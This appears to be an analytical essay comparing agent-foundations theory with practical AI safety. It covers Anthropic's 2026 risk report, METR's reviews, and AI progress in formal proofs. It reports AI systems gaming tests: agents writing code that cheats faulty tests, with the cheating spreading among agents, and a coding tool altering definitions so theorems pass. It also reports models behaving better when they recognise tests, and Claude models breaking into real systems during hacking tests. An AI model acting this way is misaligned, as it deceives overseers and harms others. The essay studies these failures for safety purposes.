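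The clipping step is a counterexample to the claim about weak supervisors. It is about as weak as a supervisor can be, but no program can evade it, because it intercepts every output rather than a sample. The claim about strong supervisors assumes that they can modify themselves without restriction, but a builder can leave that ability out. The argument is more convincing when a supervisor has to judge whether a plan is harmful, because a weak supervisor might examine every line and still not see what is wrong. This is a practical difficulty, though, and no theorem about computation shows that it is permanent.

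### An argument from physics and selection

*The Control Problem*, an essay on an online forum, argues for impossibility mainly on physical grounds. It defines artificial general intelligence as learning machinery that can maintain and replace all its own parts without people. Keeping such machinery safe requires detecting its effects on the world, modeling and simulating them, comparing the results with what people need, and correcting any problems. But sensors miss most of what happens, small disturbances can grow unpredictably, and corrections arrive late. The essay argues that the errors from each step compound, so many effects will escape control.

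It then argues that the uncontrolled effects will tend toward conditions that suit the machinery, because parts that happen to create good conditions for their own survival and reproduction will become more common, whatever goals the designers gave the system. The essay calls this *substrate-needs convergence*. Those conditions differ from the ones people need. For example, chip makers have to melt silicon at over 1,400 °C, while people need something close to room temperature. The essay concludes that, over a long enough time, the machinery would change the planet until people could no longer live on it.

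Neither the theorems about programs nor the reply that a builder needs to verify only one program covers this process, because the argument concerns machinery that keeps changing after people have built it. But the essay deliberately leaves out its formal reasoning, and the informal version has a large gap because it doesn't show that incomplete control is inadequate. All control is incomplete, and a thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule in it. The essay says the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control, but it doesn't estimate either amount. Selection also needs changes that survive and spread, and a system that copies its parts accurately and removes faulty ones could slow that process. Whether it could do so indefinitely is an open question, and the essay gives no figures that would help answer it.

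The essay compares safe general AI to a perpetual motion machine, which people spent centuries trying to build. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because it would violate well-tested laws, but nobody has identified a comparable law that safe AI would violate. The essay is right, however, that years of effort don't show that a solution exists. It quotes Yampolskiy's statement from 2021 that nobody had published a rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable even in principle. It also suggests that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a solution should spend a few million finding out whether one exists, which seems sensible even if the essay's own argument fails.

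Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, claims that people are not on course to solve the problem of making AI safe in practice, in time and on the first critical try. In a 2022 list of his reasons for expecting disaster, he says that he isn't making "a much stronger claim about things that are impossible in principle". People could fail for the reasons he gives even if a safe design exists.

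## How does making actual AI systems safe differ from solving these problems?

Conversely, people might run a particular AI system safely for years while every problem in agent foundations stayed open. The dam's owners could pay an engineer to watch the controller, let it move the gates only slightly each hour, and switch it off whenever forecasters expected a flood. These precautions might keep the valley from flooding, but they wouldn't explain how a controller can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

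Researchers in agent foundations want a general theory that covers every agent of some kind, including agents nobody will ever build. They succeed when they have a proof, or a definition that survives every counterexample anyone can think of. A safety team wants one system to behave acceptably where people will use it, and the team succeeds when it has good evidence that the risk is low enough to go ahead. The acceptable level of risk depends on what people stand to gain and lose, so two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to go ahead.

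Making actual AI systems safe also involves deadlines, which foundational problems don't have. Turing's argument would have been just as valid in 1946 as it was in 1936, but a company has to decide by some date whether to use a new model, and if the safety evidence isn't ready, it decides without it.

### A claim that the risk was low

The evidence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is of the practical kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low as of 15 July 2026. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The assessment mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model, called only Model 2, that Anthropic was using internally. It rests on eight claims, which in plainer words are these:

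1. The models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm is also low from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
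6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic gave four lines of evidence for claim 3. It thought that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each made such misalignment unlikely, and that two arguments about training made it only "somewhat unlikely". These can add up to "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail together. A model that was good at hiding its aims might undermine several of them at once.

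Claims 3 and 6 depend on each other in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 2% and that safeguards would fail to contain it 30% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.6%. But a model that can fool its testers is probably better than most at getting past its monitors, so the chance of both could be higher. Claim 1 is therefore especially important, because a model that can't do much harm unnoticed is less dangerous whatever its goals.

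*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment of the argument by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

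In mathematics, a true theorem with a faulty proof is still unproved. In this case, the conclusion was probably right but the argument for it was weak. That may be good enough for the models in question, but it is a poor basis for a decision about the next models, whose capabilities may not be so limited.

The limits of current AI systems are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Using other evidence as well, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

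Anthropic's own ratings have moved in the same direction. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the August report raised the rating for models that tamper with an organization's systems from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason.

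Anyone can check Turing's proof, but outsiders see only some of the evidence about a company's models. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers.

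More access would not fully solve this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may only show that the model learned to get good scores during training.

### Three problems with practical counterparts

The dam's controller could not prove that a successor following its own rule would be safe. AI companies face a practical version of this problem when they use one model to help build the next. SC Media reported that Anthropic's researchers were using Model 2 to write software and automate engineering work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed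 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A solution to the Löbian obstacle would let an agent justify handing over to a successor whose actions it can't predict. Anthropic would still have to find out whether Model 2 has good aims in the first place, because an agent with bad aims could use the same solution to pass them on. Anthropic could learn about the next model from good tests, but those tests wouldn't show what happens after ten generations in which each model helped to train and test the next.

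Companies can have people make the final decision, an option the controller lacked, so no model has to approve its own successor. This helps less the more people rely on models to do the checking. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude, for example, included a review by Claude. Soares and Fallenstein expected checking to get harder as systems gained autonomy. They wrote that engineers might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general that has to run a whole war would be a different problem.

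The problem of predicting an equal has a practical counterpart when a model can recognize a test and behave better during it. A tester trying to predict its behavior in real use is then like the matcher in matching pennies. Anthropic listed this as a limitation of its assessment, saying that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

Even if the tester and the model could predict each other as well as players with a reflective oracle do, they might reach an equilibrium in which the model behaves well only during tests. A tester might do better by building tests from records of real work, so that the model can't tell when it is being tested. This would be valuable even though it wouldn't explain how equals can predict each other in general. The tester also has advantages that no player of matching pennies has, such as being able to run the same model a thousand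 times from the same starting point.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's aims from its mistakes, and this applies to models as well as humans. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

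Claude may have believed what the testers said and made a reasonable mistake. Or it may have had signs that the systems were real and aimed only to finish the task. The difference matters a good deal to how people should judge the models. A critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the faulty set-up explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. The company later walked the letter back.

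A safety team can often manage without knowing what a model wants, because it mainly needs to know what the model will do, such as whether it would break into a real system again. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knew this for every possible situation, but in practice people lack this information. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. It had missed some records, and found a fourth incident only after it began gathering material for METR. A perfect theory of values would not have helped Anthropic find that incident, though it would have helped interpret it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

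### Cheating that spreads

Some practical failures have no clear counterpart in the theory. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could pass the test only with code written specifically to pass it, which its instructions forbade. It could also submit correct code that would fail the test, or report the fault.

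Agents running one of OpenAI's models cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", then cheated.

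Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Nobody labelled the submissions, and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Demski and Garrabrant's list covers the cheating under Goodhart's law, because passing the test was no longer a sign of good code, but it doesn't cover how the cheating spread. Tiling theorems are about when an agent would choose not to modify itself, and these agents had the same code and instructions as before. They had only read a colleague's work. FairBot doesn't fit either, because it responds to what it can prove about another program, while these agents seem to have treated "accepted" as permission.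 Vaid notes that the record may also have helped the cheating spread by showing them a method that worked.

The remedies are equally practical. Much of the cheating in new teams came from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence and an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the record included an accepted cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

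It isn't clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a company that tested the models that did copy one agent at a time would have missed most of the problem.

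### Reasons to do the theory anyway

Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing is not enough for a system that may do things its programmers never imagined. Their example was a program that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have produced this design in a simulation that included only the board's seemingly relevant features.

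They therefore wanted people to understand exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that system should solve it. Theorists can start on the first question now, but the second has to wait until the system exists. This is a good reason to want more than tests. But the radio is an awkward example for anyone who hopes to rely on proofs, because a proof about an idealized circuit board would have missed it too.

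A better argument in the same agenda is that delegating a task to AI is risky before people understand what the task is. Someone who knows probability theory can ask an AI system for faster ways to approximate the theory's answers, and can check whether they work. Without knowing the theory, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are", and would have trouble recognizing a bad reply. This also applies to safety research, and it has become more pressing now that companies use models for so much of their work.

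Soares and Fallenstein did not claim to have listed the most important safety problems. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many people were already working on it. They looked for problems that few people were studying but where progress was possible, that ordinary AI research might not solve, and that would be unsafe to delegate. A safety team at an AI company could agree with their reasoning and still work on other problems.

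Demski and Garrabrant wanted to clear up confusion about basic concepts. Altair takes a similar view in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, using proofs to understand how systems behave rather than to build a provably safe AI. One question on the agenda is how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent at all, and an answer would help anyone testing for hidden aims. On this view, a theorem can be useful even if no real system meets its conditions, just as Shannon's impossible chess machine was.

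Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving some safety problems may do harm. Company leaders and government officials can understand some problems, which Wei Dai calls *legible*, and are unlikely to allow the use of an AI system while such a problem is plainly unsolved. They may go ahead without solving problems that are obscure or fall into a common blind spot. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the obscure ones. Wei Dai concludes that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it.

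The argument shows that being hard to explain is no evidence that a problem in agent foundations is unimportant, but it doesn't show that any particular problem is important. In Wei Dai's paraphrase, Paul Christiano has pointed out that people may have to solve the easy-to-see problems first to learn how to solve the others, which counts in favour of legible work.

A commenter doubts that leaders would stop even for problems they can see. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". But Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Visible problems seem to delay companies sometimes, which partly supports Wei Dai's argument but doesn't make solving those problems a mistake.

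### Reasons to do something else

In January 2024 MIRI, the institute that shaped the field, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought the research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent foundations team left later that year. MIRI didn't say that the problems had no solutions, but its decision is still evidence against relying on this work to make the next few generations of AI systems safe, since few people had more reason to believe in it.

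The theorists are modest about what they can offer. Demski and colleagues admitted in *Understanding Trust* that their tiling theorems are far from practical advice. Altair expected even small results to take years, and thought one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining agent foundations, though Altair's own strength was theory. A commenter on the agenda agreed that the subject seemed important but worried about how anyone would know whether they were making real progress. By contrast, a safety team that removes a misleading sentence from its agents' instructions can find out the same day whether the agents cheat less.

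One of the original reasons for choosing theory has also weakened. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein argued that most of the work of aligning real systems couldn't begin until there were working designs, so researchers should start with what they could already study. Researchers can now study very capable systems directly, and Vaid's experiments would have been impossible in 2014.

Soares and Fallenstein did not think people had to solve everything in advance. They wrote that early systems smarter than humans could do some of the remaining research, if people could trust the results enough. Today, that trust would have to rest on the kind of evidence that METR found far from adequate.

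## Could these problems stay open forever, even for far more capable AI?

An AI system that people could trust completely, and that was far better at research than any human, still couldn't write a program that solves the halting problem, because Turing's argument covers every program, whoever writes it. When a theorem rules out a solution, even a brilliant researcher can only change the problem's conditions, as Fallenstein and Soares did when they limited an agent's trust to claims about what will never happen.

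A problem could stay open forever even if no theorem rules out a solution. It may have no correct answer, as with the question of which number follows 1, 2, 4, or it may have a correct answer that nobody can recognize. Suppose an AI writes equally brilliant defences of taking one box and of taking both in Newcomb's problem. If only one is sound, both people and the AI need some way to tell which. Researchers disagree about how much a more intelligent AI would help in either case.

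### What AI can already prove

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of open problems for tracking AI's mathematical abilities, counts work on this "unit distance problem" among AI's significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics.

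The statement was already precise, so nobody had to decide what would count as success. If someone can state a problem in agent foundations equally precisely, an AI can attack it in the same way. A decade of human failure is therefore weaker evidence than it once was that such a problem will stay open. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not improved for at least ten years. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, but noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

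AI has also helped with at least one small question in agent foundations. CupodBot reverses FairBot's rule: it cooperates unless it finds a short enough proof that the other program will defect. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed the outcome of a match between the two programs as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues settled it for a proof system in which "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels for two different actions. If both programs have the same limit on proof length, the argument is as follows.

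1. Swapping the two labels throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot looks for a proof that FairBot defects against it. The swap turns each program into the other, so it also turns each of these statements into the other.
3. Either both programs therefore find a proof or neither does.
4. If both did, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But FairBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and a sound system can't prove something false.
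5. So neither finds a proof. FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit.

The human researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. Over about two months, agents based on Claude wrote most of the project's 159,000 lines of computer-checked Lean code.

The outcome of a similar match is still unknown. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which means proving that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. If it can, then its proof system can also show, in about k symbols, that none of its own proofs of up to about that length ends in a contradiction. Nobody knows whether such a short proof is possible. The question may be very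 hard, but it is precise, and a computer could check a proof that answered it.

### Turning a puzzle into a statement

The mathematician Lionel Levine wrote the survey *Math for AI safety* to draw other mathematicians to problems like these, and set up a public repository where they can find open problems and submit solutions. In the September 2026 forum discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he said that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing the survey.

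One problem in the survey is to make Löb's theorem quantitative by finding how long a system's shortest proof of P can be if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P" in k symbols. Good bounds for a particular system would help researchers calculate how far two FairBots must search before they cooperate. Levine suggests first running the search in a weak system for two specific programs and recording the smallest search limit at which they cooperate.

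Another problem is how many experiments it takes to infer an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter can vary the probability of the condition and note when the agent switches treatments, which reveals how effective the agent thinks each one is. But this works only if the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function. Levine makes the problem precise by assuming this knowledge, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann were asking about an observer who doesn't know what a person wants. Levine accepts that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals and its model of the world together.

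A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of "trust", but not that the definition captures what people meant by the word. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal on the funding website Manifund, suggests writing conjectures from agent foundations in Lean and later using a lot of computing power to try to solve them. It warns that no robust tools exist for checking definitions, and reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

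People can read the definitions themselves, which works well when a theorem's statement is much shorter than its proof. It would work less well for a new theory of agents, because the definitions might be most of the achievement. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* argues that work on agent foundations differs both from mathematics, where axioms need not reflect anything in reality, and from science, where theories can be tested against observations. A definition of a good logical counterfactual, for example, has to be more than consistent, but no experiment can show what would have happened if a fixed program had given a different output.

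### Is there a precise theory to find?

In *Realism about rationality* (2018), a post that people in the field still argue about, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that there is an exact theory of rationality. A physicist can calculate momentum exactly by multiplying mass by velocity. Evolutionary fitness is also a useful concept, but nobody can write down a formula for the fitness of a particular antelope, because it depends on countless details of where and how the antelope lives. Ngo thought that many people in AI safety treated rationality as if it were like momentum, expecting to find, for example, an ideal decision theory or a single correct degree of belief for any given evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He suspected that rationality was more like fitness.

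Abram Demski replied that his view was closer to the comparison with fitness, and that this hardly affected whether the research was worth doing. Biologists consider fitness important without worrying much about how exact the concept is.

That is a good reason to continue the research, but it also suggests the research may never end. Biologists can prove theorems about fitness in simplified populations and use them to understand real ones, without ever finding the formula for fitness. The tiling theorems and logical induction may be similar. If so, researchers could keep learning useful things about rational choice without ever settling what it is.

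In the 2026 discussion, one participant recalled that in about 2012 to 2014 MIRI described AI alignment as more of a mathematical problem than a programming problem, and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. Another replied that many of these problems were "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". Programs are so complicated and varied that it is hard to prove anything about them in general. Specialists in computability make progress by working where there is enough structure, but agent foundations has involved proofs about programs from the start. The commenter gave logical counterfactuals as an example of an ill-defined problem. Because these don't exist, even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about such questions agreed with the commenter.

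AI's recent results weaken the complaint about difficulty more than the complaint about definitions. AI agents that can write tens of thousands of lines of checked proof may cope with messy programs better than people do, but they can't prove that a list of properties is the right one. The commenter thought progress was possible, but that someone would have to find formal versions of the problems that are tractable and still relevant to AI.

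A researcher who had worked on these questions was more pessimistic and doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. In this researcher's experience, people rarely keep a large unresolved question in mind for years while still making progress on it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who thinks many unsolved problems in AI safety are mathematical, but that mathematicians tend to cope with heavy things by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". An AI that solves such puzzles quickly could make this habit worse, because people could always find another to give it.

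These are judgements about what has worked so far. The post *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* notes that the field's progress has not made its goal feel closer, which might suggest that the question is ill-posed, though nobody has shown that it is. People try, fail and give up. It proposes looking for a principled refutation, modelled on Immanuel Kant's attempt to refute every argument for God's existence by identifying the only three concepts of God on which such arguments could rely. Such a refutation would cover even theories not yet proposed, as Turing's proof covers every halting checker. If the attempt failed, it might point to an unexplored direction.

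### Knowing when philosophy has gone well

Wei Dai came to a more general worry through decision theory. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes moving from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability, and then to decision theory, each time to find out where the previous subject came from. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so he began to ask what they were doing. That question belongs to *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well.

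Wei Dai considers a question philosophical until people have a usable method for answering it and explicitly understand that method. Mathematicians can explain what makes a proof valid, and chemists can explain why an experiment supports a conclusion. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 without agreeing on how to settle it. If people can't describe good philosophical reasoning, they will struggle to train an AI to do it or to tell whether it has succeeded.

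In a June 2026 interview with the research organization Forethought, Wei Dai discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. It might lag because a company can train a model on millions of mathematical problems and have a computer reward every valid proof, but has no comparable way to reward a correct theory of counterfactuals.

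Few people were working on this problem in 2023. Wei Dai described the positions of four people he knew, which did not reassure him. One expected that the first aligned AI would make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and that the copies could then answer the philosophical questions. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy and was fairly sure it would work. The other two took the problem seriously but spent their time on something else.

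One commenter, who was building a company, called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad" because thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. The commenter also argued that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality, and would learn more philosophy by trying to build an institution. Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had clarified this way. The commenter replied that running a company had helped with practical decisions and with understanding one's own values. That may be true, but it is hard to see what anyone could learn about Newcomb's problem by running a company, since the two sides already agree on who ends up richer.

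In July 2026 another critic argued that solving metaphilosophy is either impossible or, in most cases, possible only for a superintelligent AI, so it can't guide anyone's work today. The critic also worried that people might use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as pausing AI development, without showing why the problem needed solving. The critic preferred to combine narrower philosophical questions with politics, because people with different values might be able to make deals that give each of them most of what they want, even if they never agree.

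Others replied that at least a few people should study the broad question, because people who judge plans the wrong way may also be wrong about which questions they can safely ignore. That is a fair reason to support some of this work, but the critic seems right that "solve metaphilosophy" is not a task anyone can start on. The question "What would count as evidence for one decision theory over another?" is narrower, and answering it would still help anyone who had to judge an AI's answer.

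The commenter with the company also suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Wei Dai had considered this possibility and wished that more people would study it. Another participant thought it made the subject more important. If there is no right answer, a more intelligent AI has nothing to discover, so people can't leave the matter to it. They would need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand over any decisions.

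### Reasons to expect more from AI

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks such systems would likely at least come closer than humans do. He rates current models as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

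One of his general reasons is that philosophy needs hardly any experiments, so AI systems could work through it quickly. Another is that advanced AI systems could think an enormous amount about how to make AI better at philosophy, though he admits that designing a good method might already require the ability to answer questions whose answers nobody can verify.

His other reason is that people already know things they can't verify. They know that stars don't vanish when they move beyond the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago already looking ancient. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, so this knowledge was a by-product of general intelligence, but AI developers could aim for it directly.

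This argument shows that a belief can be reasonable without a test, but it is less helpful for questions on which philosophers disagree. Adelstein also claims to know that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, is one third. If he is right, a correct answer has been available for years and many experts haven't recognized it.

Two of Adelstein's proposals address recognition. In the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers use the grades to train better systems, which then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write, and Adelstein concedes that this may stop being true at some level. The ideal follower of Kant might also reason exactly as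 well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case the grades would give no basis for choosing between them. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

In the other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test which system does best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust it on questions whose answers nobody can check. Adelstein considers this arguably the most promising plan, but accepts that good moral reasoning may need to start from the right intuitions, which a system that succeeds in science might lack.

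Two AI systems with perfect records in mathematics and forecasting could still disagree about Newcomb's problem in decision theory, because that dispute is about which choice is rational, not about what will happen. Their records would give no reason to prefer one system's answer over the other's.

Adelstein also suggests trusting AI systems where different methods lead to the same answer. Such agreement would be good evidence if the systems were independent, but he expects them to pick up many human intuitions from their training text, so they might agree only because they share those intuitions. If they disagreed, people would still have to work out whether the question was ill-posed or just too hard for the systems.

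AI could make progress in philosophy without anyone having to trust its verdicts. A single example about a bridge refuted Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length separates real counterfactuals from spurious ones. An AI might find many such counterexamples, and people could check each one themselves.
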